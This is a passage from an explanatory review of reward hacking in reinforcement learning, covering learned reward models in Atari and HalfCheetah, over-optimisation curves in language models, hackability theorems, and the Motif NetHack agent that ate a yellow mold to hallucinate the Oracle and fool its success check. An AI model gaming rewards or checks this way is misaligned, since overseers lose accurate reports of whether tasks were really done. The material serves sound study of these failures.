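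### Reward models that can't train a second policy

A new policy can also fail because it starts out much worse than the play in the labelled clips. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. The true reward depends on forward speed, with a penalty for forceful movements. They call the original policy, which supplies the clips, the "sampler", and a new policy trained on the frozen reward model the "relearner".

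A synthetic annotator compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, or from 20,000 to 160,000 steps between rounds. At each setting, they did ten runs and trained five relearners on each resulting reward model, giving 50 relearners.

With more training, the samplers (the agents trained alongside the reward models) got better, but their relearners got worse. Judging the reward models by their samplers would therefore have ranked the settings in the wrong order.

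McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips used to train the reward model are the cause. In an example from the longest setting, nearly all the clips showed high-reward running, because the sampler had become good so early. In an example from the shortest setting, the clips covered the range from bad to good much more evenly. A reward model trained on few clips of the transition from stumbling to running may give poor guidance to a policy early in training. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, for instance by adding clips of policies early in training to the longest runs.

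If they are right, this failure differs from the one in Atari, where the agents in Hero and Private Eye lost a good score as they trained. Stopping earlier would have saved some of that score, but it doesn't help a policy that never gets good. Keeping old comparisons may help. The 2018 Atari study kept all of them, but the 2017 study trained its reward model on only the latest 3,000, so a model taken from the end of a run would have lost most of its information about beginners.

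The effect did not appear in a 10-by-10 grid world with a reward in one corner. Relearners did slightly better there than their samplers, and longer training did them no significant harm. The learned reward drifted away from the true one after 400,000 steps, as measured directly by the distance between them, but this made no practical difference.

A second grid world shows that reward errors in places the sampler rarely visits can matter a lot. A wall with a narrow gap divides the 20-by-20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. Samplers learned to do so, which left few clips of the outside, and the reward models sometimes wrongly gave squares there a high reward. With a single reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward models reduced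 these errors, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same in both cases.

McKinney and colleagues argue that if a learned reward can't train a new policy, the method has learned a policy and not really a reward function. A game studio that wants one agent for one game may not care, because it can keep the agent and discard the reward model. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm, or who treats the reward model as a record of what the raters wanted.

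Fixed learned rewards can work, as they did in the Gran Turismo experiments by Muslimani and colleagues. But the reward in those experiments was a formula with only a few adjustable weights on quantities that people had chosen, so it could go wrong in far fewer ways than a network that computes reward from pixels.

### How well online feedback prevents hacking

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. They took this as a sign that keeping a person in the training loop effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari games. Raters can label an exploit as soon as it takes up a significant share of the agent's play. They compared this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs chosen to fool it.

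In the comparison behind this claim, the frozen models received no new labels and were also used to train a new agent, which could reach situations the original agent never visited. Stopping the labels partway through a run while continuing to train the same agent would have isolated the effect of the labels, but the researchers do not report doing this. The 2017 test with early labels comes closer to this and supports the same conclusion, so the general advice to keep labelling seems sound.

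Even online training consists of short periods with a fixed reward model. In the 2018 study, the model stayed fixed for 100,000 steps at a time with synthetic labels, and for roughly 1.2 million steps with human ones. Under the published schedule, new labels also fell from about 50 comparisons per 100,000 steps at the start of training to about five at the end. If an exploit appears in 5 per cent of clips, there is a 40 per cent chance that the ten clips in five comparisons will include it, and if it appears in 30 per cent, the chance is 97 per cent. The reward model then trains on a random selection from all the comparisons so far, of which the five new ones make up less than 0.1 per cent. An exploit that appears late may therefore last for several rounds before there are enough new labels to correct the reward model.

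This may partly explain some setbacks that the researchers saw during online training. In some runs, especially when the labels contained errors, the game score dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, the same pattern as with a frozen model. The scores recovered, but a designer who stopped training during one of these drops would have had a bad agent with a high predicted reward.

Most of the evidence also comes from a synthetic annotator, whose judgments aren't affected by near misses because they are based on the score. A person watching a 1.7-second clip of Private Eye might well believe the agent was about to catch the suspect. Krakovna and colleagues write that additional feedback can correct an agent's attempts to exploit a reward model, but this works only if the raters can see the exploit. They could not see it when a robot claw only appeared to grasp an object.

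Human raters would also struggle to spot the problem with the Pong volleys, because any short clip from an endless volley shows an agent returning the ball competently. A rater who follows the instruction to judge only the events in the clip has no reason to mark it down. To see the problem, the rater would have to notice over many clips that nobody ever scores.

Whether hacking persisted under online feedback also depends on the definition of hacking. The 2018 agents that dropped the ball on purpose or got stuck in pointless repetition did so while raters were still labelling their play. Ibarz and colleagues attribute these failures to a reward that differed from the game's score, and discuss them separately from hacking. But the behaviour earned reward from the learned model and was probably not what the raters wanted, so it counts as hacking by the definition used here. Online feedback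 can correct a reward model whose predictions differ from the raters' judgements, but it doesn't help if those judgements imply the wrong reward.

People can also be slow or irregular. Christiano and colleagues suspect that their contractors' uneven pace concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations, and they give this as one possible reason why human labels sometimes did worse than synthetic ones. Replacing the person with a vision-language model, as *VLM-AR3L* does, makes frequent relabelling easier. But this method compares single images, in which a near miss may be even harder to recognise than in a clip.

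*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that feedback on an agent's behaviour comes only after the agent has done something wrong. In a video game, such a mistake wastes little more than computing time, but a physical robot could break its own hardware or injure somebody before a rater has seen a clip of its behaviour.

Online feedback also corrects overrated play much more than underrated play. A policy seeks out play that the reward model overrates, so those mistakes soon appear in the clips, but it avoids underrated play, so raters may never see it. For example, if a Pong reward model gave no reward for winning a point, comparing one volley with another would not reveal the mistake. The agent would have to win a point by accident, and a rater would have to compare that clip with another.

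## How harm grows with optimisation, and what has been proved

The experiments with frozen reward models show that more training can turn a good policy into a bad one, but not how much training is too much or whether the damage follows a pattern. Some researchers have tried to answer these questions by measurement and others by proof. The most detailed measurements come from language models.

### How far a policy has moved

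Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two responses the gold model preferred. The starting policy was a language model that had learned to imitate answers written by people. They optimised it against a proxy and used the gold model to score the results at each stage.

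To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting policy gives response $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after optimisation. Suppose a game agent starts out pressing left and right equally often. If it changes to pressing left 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If it only ever presses left, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The figures would be the same for the right button, even if that button crashed the car, because the divergence measures change and not improvement.

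The researchers optimised using ordinary reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. The divergence depends only on $n$ and equals $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 0.6 nats for 4 responses and 5.9 for 1,000.

### Two curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the following formulas fitted the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average:

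$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ reflects how much true improvement the optimisation brings, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods.

With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the gain for best-of-n is 0.9 at $d=1$ and 2.1 at $d=3$. The slope, $\alpha-2\beta d$, reaches zero at $d=5$, where the gain peaks at 2.5. The gain then shrinks to zero at $d=10$, where the optimised policy is no better than the initial one. The proxy score typically keeps rising, so a designer who watched only the proxy would see no reason to stop.

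The peak in this example is at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion responses per prompt to reach. The largest real test used 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats. It is still good evidence for the best-of-n formula, because the researchers chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 responses and then checked that it held at 60,000.

For reinforcement learning with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the gain peaks at about 1.4 when $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, or about 2.7, and falls to zero when $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, or about 7.4. The formula probably fails for very small changes, since it implies an infinitely steep rise at $d=0$.

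Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement or damage, so KL divergence can't be used to determine which of two methods has optimised harder. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Why the true score falls

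Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. On average, each extra point of proxy score then brings

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true score. With variances of 4 and 1, this is 0.8 points. Selecting for a high proxy score wastes a fifth of the apparent gain, but it never makes the result worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good ways of playing, the true variance was zero, so the whole gain was noise.

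Gao and colleagues expect that distribution shift mainly causes the fall. They interpret $\alpha$ as reflecting the noise and $\beta$ as mostly reflecting the shift, but they did not run an experiment that separates the two effects.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) offers a simple model of a learned reward that partly tracks the wrong thing. It writes the reward as

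$$r=a\,q+(1-a)\,s,$$

where $q$ is the true chance that people will accept the output, $s$ is a spurious feature that the comparisons happened to favour, and $a$ is the weight on the truth. Say a clean drive has $q=0.9$ and $s=0$, while a flashy one has $q=0.5$ and $s=1$. With $a=0.7$, the clean drive earns 0.63 and the flashy one 0.65. A policy that began by choosing each half the time would see its true acceptance fall from 70 to 50 per cent as training pushed it towards flashy driving, even though 70 per cent of the weight was on the right thing.

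### What moves the peak

Larger proxy models were more robust. As they grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly, while $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning hardly changed. In the invented example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d=2.7$ to $d=4.5$ and raises the best gain from 1.4 to 1.8. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

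Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers compared only two sizes, and experiments with hand-written rewards have produced different results.

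The reinforcement-learning formula also suggests how much fresh labels might help. Suppose a designer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and fits a new reward model before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final score rises by

$$\beta\,d\,\ln k.$$

With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $d=4$, a single round gives a gain of about 1.2, and four rounds give 4. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they note that it must fail when rounds are too short. It agrees with the Atari evidence in favour of online feedback.

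A gold model is an imperfect substitute for people because it is a neural network much like the proxies, and may share errors with them that people would not make. The set-up also leaves out any difference between the labels and what raters want, such as when a robot claw only appears to hold an object. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves in a second language task, WebGPT. In the Atari runs with frozen reward models, the true score also rises and then collapses, but it is plotted against training time, so these runs don't test the formulas. Later experiments in small simulated worlds found the same rise and fall, though in a minority of cases.

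### Stronger agents in Riverraid

Pan and colleagues studied hand-written proxies and varied policy size much more widely. Depending on the environment, their largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as their smallest.

In Riverraid, the agent receives the raw pixels and chooses among 18 combinations of moving and shooting. One of the game's two proxies, the "pacifist" one, penalises shooting, and the other penalises jerky movement too little. Larger networks did no harm with either proxy, and the only harm came from longer training with the movement proxy.

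Pan and colleagues found that behaviour changed suddenly as the networks grew for four of their nine proxies, three in simulated traffic and one in a simulated epidemic. They call these changes phase transitions. Neither Riverraid proxy led to one. In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge with slight disruption to the other traffic. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic fast but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

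In the epidemic task, the proxy covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both infections and average restrictions low. The researchers counted this as harmful because the public might not accept restrictions without visible signs of infection. Whether the policy was worse depends on how much that reaction matters, so the traffic example is the clearer failure.

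Capabilities other than size also affected the true reward. When the traffic agents could control their acceleration more finely, their proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. Better infection testing slightly lowered the true reward in the epidemic task.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that larger language models did not over-optimise more, but the experiments differ in several ways. Gao and colleagues started from policies that already imitated people and measured how far each had moved, whereas Pan and colleagues compared the policies that training produced. A large network may hack a reward because it moves further from its starting policy in the same training run, rather than because it does more damage at a given distance. Neither study tested this explanation.

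Pan and colleagues ran 30 episodes with each policy they checked and calculated the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. The correlation was lower for trained agents than for agents early in training, but it was still clearly positive in most cases where hacking occurred, so checking for a positive correlation would have missed most of the failures. A correlation across one policy's episodes is weak evidence about how the rewards will relate under a policy that training has yet to find.

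### Spotting a policy that has changed

Because a sudden change gives little warning, Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable. Without seeing the true reward, it must decide whether another policy is also acceptable. The task uses the traffic and epidemic simulations, not Riverraid.

Their simple detectors run the unknown policy and compare its action probabilities at each step with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. Some detectors average the differences over an episode, and others take the range between the largest and the smallest. The table gives the chance that a detector assigns a higher suspicion score to a random problematic policy than to a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. (Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are two standard measures of the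 difference between probability distributions.)

| Task and fault in the proxy | Problematic policies | Average difference (Jensen–Shannon) | Range of differences (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured in too small an area | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of journey time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
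| Epidemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 88.1% |

Every detector did poorly on at least one task, and a designer would not know beforehand which one to trust. The samples are also small. The first row uses only 21 pairs of policies, so one pair changes the result by almost 5 points.

A detector of this kind responds to any departure from the trusted policy. It would flag a driver who parked on the slip road, but it could also flag one who found a faster line through a corner. It is most useful when people can examine the flagged policies afterwards.

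### When two rewards never disagree

Measurements cover only the proxies that somebody chose to test. A proof can cover every proxy in some class, if its assumptions hold.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* asks when a designer can improve a policy on the proxy without any risk of making it worse on the true reward. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under one reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the other. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the set under consideration such that

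$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. Two policies may still score equally under one reward and differently under the other, but the two rewards never rank them in opposite orders.

The main theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It covers the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. If two rewards are unhackable on this set, then either they rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same return. A useful proxy that simplifies the true reward is therefore always hackable.

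The condition is so strict because policies can be chosen at random. Suppose two racing rewards agree on the best policy and the worst, and the designer rescales both so that the worst scores 0 and the best scores 1. A middling policy scores 0.5 on the proxy and 0.7 on the true reward. A driver who picks at random before the race, using the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst otherwise, averages 0.6 on both rewards. The proxy therefore ranks this driver above the middling policy, while the true reward ranks the driver below it. To rule out every such reversal, the two rewards must give each policy the same rescaled score, which means they rank all policies identically.

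Rolling dice once before the race means remembering the outcome, so this argument doesn't directly cover policies that look only at the current state. The theorem covers those too. It relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Ignoring bad policies doesn't help. The result still holds if the designer considers only policies that come close to the best possible return, or only those that are nearly free of randomness.

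This result no longer holds for a finite list of policies. As long as at least two of the policies behave differently, for any reward there is a second reward that is unhackable with respect to it, ranks the policies differently, and still distinguishes some of them. The paper illustrates this with a robot that either cleans or ignores each of three rooms. If all three rooms are equally valuable, a reward that includes only two of them is unhackable. A reward that includes only one room, the attic, is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth more. Broadly, a designer can leave out details if the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail that remains.

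The paper acknowledges that its definition is strict. It counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, including pairs that training would never reach, and does not distinguish trivial losses from huge ones. It also counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, even though an agent trained on the proxy is unlikely to discover it.

Riverraid shows that a hackable proxy reward does not always lead to harm in practice. The agents that used the bug to halt their plane earned a high pacifist reward but hardly any points, so the proxy reward and the game's score can diverge. Yet making the networks larger raised both.

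### Leaving out something that matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of attributes. A person's utility rises with every attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from growing together. A robot improves a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes, and it continues for as long as the resources allow.

Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy rewards.

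Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement are at 1 and the other two at 7, so utility is 16. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards them, utility first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and utility has fallen to about 14.1, lower than at the start.

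The damage in this example is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. The second theorem gives two conditions under which there is no such limit. First, changing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. The first condition is also necessary, because without it someone could construct an incomplete proxy that avoids this outcome.

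These assumptions fit a mature system better than an agent that is just starting to learn a game. The theorem describes the eventual outcome, when the robot can increase the proxy only by taking resources from something else. A Riverraid agent that is still learning to steer can improve its survival and its score together. Most games also limit how bad an episode can get.

The same model supports changing the reward during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the example, revenue and engagement start with the highest sensitivities, so rewarding them is right at first. All four sensitivities become equal when the attributes reach 5. Utility peaks at that point, so the designer should stop or choose another proxy.

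A person who keeps rewarding the most sensitive attributes can provably guarantee improvement until the sensitivities even out. The guarantee assumes that the robot wastes no resources, that it changes the world slowly compared with how often the person intervenes, and that the person knows what matters most at each moment. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

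### A corner in the space of policies

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall. They use the same kind of finite environment as the hackability theorem and represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and training moves the policy as far as it can in that direction.

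An invented race shows the idea in two dimensions. Driving at full speed gives 10 units of progress and 2 tokens per race. Taking detours gives 7 units of progress and 8 tokens, and staying parked gives neither. By choosing randomly among these policies, the agent can reach any average inside the triangle they form. The designer wants only progress, but the proxy is progress plus 0.6 times the number of tokens.

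Suppose the agent starts with 1 unit of progress and 1 token. At first it can gain both, and it moves straight across the triangle until it reaches the far edge, with about 8.3 units of progress and 5.4 tokens. From there, it can gain more tokens only by losing progress. That trade still raises the proxy, so the agent moves along the edge to the detour policy, and its progress falls from 8.3 to 7.

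If each token had been worth 0.4 instead of 0.6, the agent would have moved the other way and ended up driving at full speed. The switch happens at 0.5, where the proxy points about 27 degrees away from the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues describe the same threshold. A proxy can drift away from the true reward without causing harm until the best policy under the proxy jumps to a different corner. The angle at which this happens depends on the shape of the solid, and therefore on the game.

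They use the geometry to derive an early-stopping method that provably avoids the fall. The method requires an upper bound, $\theta$, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the next step of training makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy, it makes an angle of at most $\theta+\varphi$ with the true reward, which must rise if this sum is below 90 degrees. In the race, $\theta$ is about 31 degrees. The first stretch is safe because $\varphi=0$, but $\varphi$ is about 86 degrees along the edge, so the method stops the agent at 8.3 units of progress. A designer who can't bound the angle between the proxy and the true reward gets no guarantee, and a cautious bound may stop training while the policy is still improving.

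To see how common the fall is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states. They drew pairs of random rewards, used one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by gradually blending in the other. They controlled optimisation by varying how strictly the policy pursued the proxy, rather than how long it trained. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward fell from an earlier peak.

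This percentage doesn't carry over to real games, because designers don't choose rewards at random and these environments had at most a few hundred states. It is more informative when compared with the hackability theorem. Nearly all of these proxies must have been hackable, since they weren't equivalent to the true reward, yet about four-fifths of the cases showed no fall in true reward.

### A small average error

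Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error in a learned reward does not guarantee low regret, which is how far a policy's true return falls short of the best possible. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) report in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that Fluri and colleagues divide this shortfall by the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so regret ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

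A reward model can have a small average error and still lead to a policy with high regret. Suppose racing properly earns 1 point per step, sitting in the gravel beside the track earns nothing, and one labelled step in 1,000 shows a car in the gravel. A reward model that is exactly right on the track but gives 5 points per step in the gravel has an average error of 0.005 points across the labelled steps. The policy that maximises this reward parks in the gravel and has a regret of 1 point per step, the maximum.

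A small enough average error does limit how much the policy can lose, provided the labels cover every situation. If each situation makes up at least a share $p$ of the labelled steps, an average error of $\varepsilon$ means the reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon/p$ anywhere. The policy trained on it then loses at most $2\varepsilon/p$ per step compared with the best one. With $p$ at one in 1,000, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 points per step requires an average error below 0.00005, a hundred times smaller than in the example. A game played from pixels has far more than 1,000 situations, and most never appear in the labels, so the guarantee is of very little use there.

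Tien and colleagues found the same pattern with their spinning robot arm. Online feedback helps because once the agent starts parking in gravel, gravel is no longer rare in the labelled data.

### How much is lost

Marklund and colleagues object that we can know a pair of rewards is hackable without knowing whether the resulting policy will be helpful or harmful, let alone catastrophic. The objection is sound, and the paper that defined hackability largely concedes it. It applies less to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who compare the outcome with the starting state and give conditions for unlimited loss.

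A slight error in the proxy can also make an agent lose nearly all of the intended reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that give some reward for reaching a useful intermediate state as well as for the final goal. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward $M$, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Under the proxy, the agent can average $M/20$ per step by staying at the intermediate state. If $M$ is 100 and each success is followed by 1,000 steps of waiting, pursuing the goal averages about 0.1 points per step and staying put averages 5, so the agent never pursues the goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that kept barely missing the key had found a similar loop.

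Regret measures the size of a loss, but Marklund and colleagues consider it the wrong scale for judging harm. A policy can fall well short of the best possible and still leave people better off than having no agent at all. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value, $V^{\varnothing}$, is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. A performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

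$$V\le \eta\,V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)\,V^{\varnothing}.$$

In an $\eta$-catastrophic outcome, the agent has undone at least a fraction $\eta$ of what distinguishes the present world and its likely future from an arbitrary one. A robot that breaks a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. In a small grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is zero, so any result of 3.9 or less is at least 0.5-catastrophic.

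Their larger example is Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. A person who has spent a long time building a city considers bringing in an AI agent to help. Here, the course of events unrelated to the person's wishes is the one that the shortest computer program can describe, such as filling the world with random blocks or with air. Such a program is too short to specify a beautiful city or a hateful one. The orthogonal value is therefore roughly equal to the value of having no city, which is much worse than the baseline but much better than what a malicious agent could do. The argument is informal and depends to some extent on the programming language.

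The definition provides a scale, but it doesn't predict when training on a faulty reward will lead to a catastrophe. It also averages over the uncertainty the designer has before anyone writes down the objective, so it is more a measure of a method for building agents than of any single policy.

On this scale, most failures in games are mild. The CoastRunners agent circled in the lagoon instead of finishing the race, which left the designers roughly where they would have been if they hadn't run it. Its regret was still large, because an ordinary player can finish the course. An Atari game also starts afresh after every episode, whereas an agent that tore down the Minecraft city would destroy work that a restart couldn't restore unless somebody had saved a copy.

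## Game rewards produced by language and vision models

People are slow to compare clips, and a synthetic annotator only works in a game that already has a score. A large model pretrained on text or images can replace both. The researcher states a goal in words, and the model picks which of two descriptions or pictures of play better meets that goal. The policy then trains on a reward model fitted to these choices, because calling the large model at every step would be slow.

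### Motif: comparing messages in NetHack

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to NetHack, the dungeon game in which agents trained on the score had stayed on the early levels killing monsters. NetHack prints short messages, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", on 10 to 20 per cent of its screens, and *Motif* used these messages as descriptions of play.

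The researchers collected about 10 million observations from agents at different stages of training on the game's score, and sampled 500,000 pairs. For each pair, they asked Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, which observation's message showed better play. They prompted the model to recall information about NetHack, analyse both messages and then choose one or neither. They also included a hint that good agents kill monsters, collect gold and go down stairs. They then fitted a reward model to the answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, which others had used for human comparisons. The reward model receives only the message text, not a picture of the dungeon.

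Klissarov and colleagues then adjusted the reward in two ways. They set it to zero for any message that scored below the median, and divided the rest by the cube of $N(m)$, the number of times message $m$ had appeared in the episode:

$$r_{\text{learned}}(m)=\frac{\hat r(m)}{N(m)^{3}}.$$

The reward for a message is divided by the cube of the number of times it has appeared, so the second appearance earns an eighth of the first reward and the third a twenty-seventh. Repeating a message forever therefore earns only about 1.2 times its first reward in total, which rules out most loops like the one in CoastRunners. When the researchers removed the division, the agent fell into endless loops, trying to use armour and weapons that its controls did not let it handle.

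The reward model was frozen while the policy trained, a setup that had led to exploits in Atari. Even so, averaged over ten runs, agents trained on the learned reward alone got a higher NetHack score than agents trained on the score itself. Training on both raised the score further.

Agents trained on the score hurried down the dungeon for points and gold before they were strong enough to survive there, while those trained on the learned reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The score-trained agents killed their pet in 99.4 per cent of games, because this earns points and stops the pet from taking later kills. Agents trained on the learned reward did so in 33.4 per cent of games, though this figure varied widely. Most players would not want to kill their pet, so here the learned reward matched human intent better than the game's score.

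Klissarov and colleagues attribute part of the gain to rewards that arrive early. Llama 2 favoured messages about opening doors, which often comes before progress, so the agent did not have to discover the link between the two itself. Early rewards also caused the near-miss exploits in Atari, but dividing the reward by the event's count limits how much an agent can earn by repeating it.

The learned reward helped most in tasks with rare rewards. When the task rewarded agents only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents without Motif never succeeded, even with a standard novelty bonus. On the easier task of reaching the second level, the novelty bonus eventually did better than Motif.

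### The agent that hallucinated the Oracle

In the hardest task in the Motif paper, the agent earns 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down, and nothing for anything else. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Agents trained on this reward plus the learned one succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, according to the paper's text, though Dharna and colleagues put the figure at 40 per cent.

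When the researchers examined how the agent played, they found that its high success rate came from exploiting the program that checks for success. The agent almost never went past the first level. It survived there, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which makes a NetHack character hallucinate and see monsters as other creatures. The agent then approached another monster, avoided attacking it, and tried to stay alive until that monster looked like the Oracle. Because the program checks how a nearby character appears, it counted the task as complete.

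Two rewards were at work. One was the learned reward from Llama 2's comparisons, and the other was the task reward, which came from a success check that people had written. The agent trained on a weighted sum:

$$r=0.1\,r_{\text{learned}}+10\,r_{\text{task}}.$$

With these weights, success in the Oracle task earns 500 points, while a new message with a learned reward of 2 earns 0.2. The learned reward could teach the agent to fight and survive, but one success is worth as much as 2,500 such messages.

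Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that an agent misbehaves when trained on a combination of rewards, each of which leads to aligned behaviour on its own. An invented racing example shows that this can happen even if both rewards seem sensible:

| Way of driving | Reward for speed | Reward for avoiding contact | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing through traffic | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
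| Staying behind traffic | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Passing traffic on the grass | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

An agent trained on either reward alone stays on the track, but one trained on the sum drives on the grass.

The Oracle case fits this pattern less well, because the task reward gives the full 50 points for a hallucinated Oracle. Suppose an agent could reach the real Oracle in 5 per cent of games and hallucinate one in 30 per cent. It would average 2.5 points of task reward from reaching the real Oracle and 15 from hallucinating. Agents trained only on the task reward did not hallucinate, but they did not find the Oracle either, so their behaviour is little evidence about whether the reward is sound. The phrase accurately describes what happened in training and is a useful warning against testing rewards only one at a time, but the success check was already wrong before anyone added a learned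 reward.

The learned reward made the agent capable enough to exploit the fault. It may also have encouraged eating, since its highest-scoring messages included two that offer the player a corpse to eat. The researchers had changed the controls so that the agent could eat items it was carrying, which the standard interface mostly prevented. They did not test whether either of these led the agent to the mold. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers speculated that earlier algorithms had not found the exploit because they explored less deeply.

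### Correcting the check, or rewording the prompt

Klissarov and colleagues then corrected the check to count success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still solved the task, though less often. The researchers suggest that mentioning the Oracle in the prompt might help, because the Oracle lives in only one of the dungeon's two branches, but they did not try this.

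In another experiment, they kept the faulty check and changed the prompt. The new prompt called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked Llama 2 to comment on uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement. It meant nearly the same thing as the original, but the agent now went down the dungeon to find the real Oracle.

Correcting the check and rewording the prompt each stopped the hack, but correcting the check is the better repair because it removes the reward for a hallucinated Oracle, no matter how the agent explores. The reworded prompt leaves that reward in place, so longer training or another small change in wording could bring the behaviour back. No one could have predicted from reading the two prompts which one would lead to hallucination.

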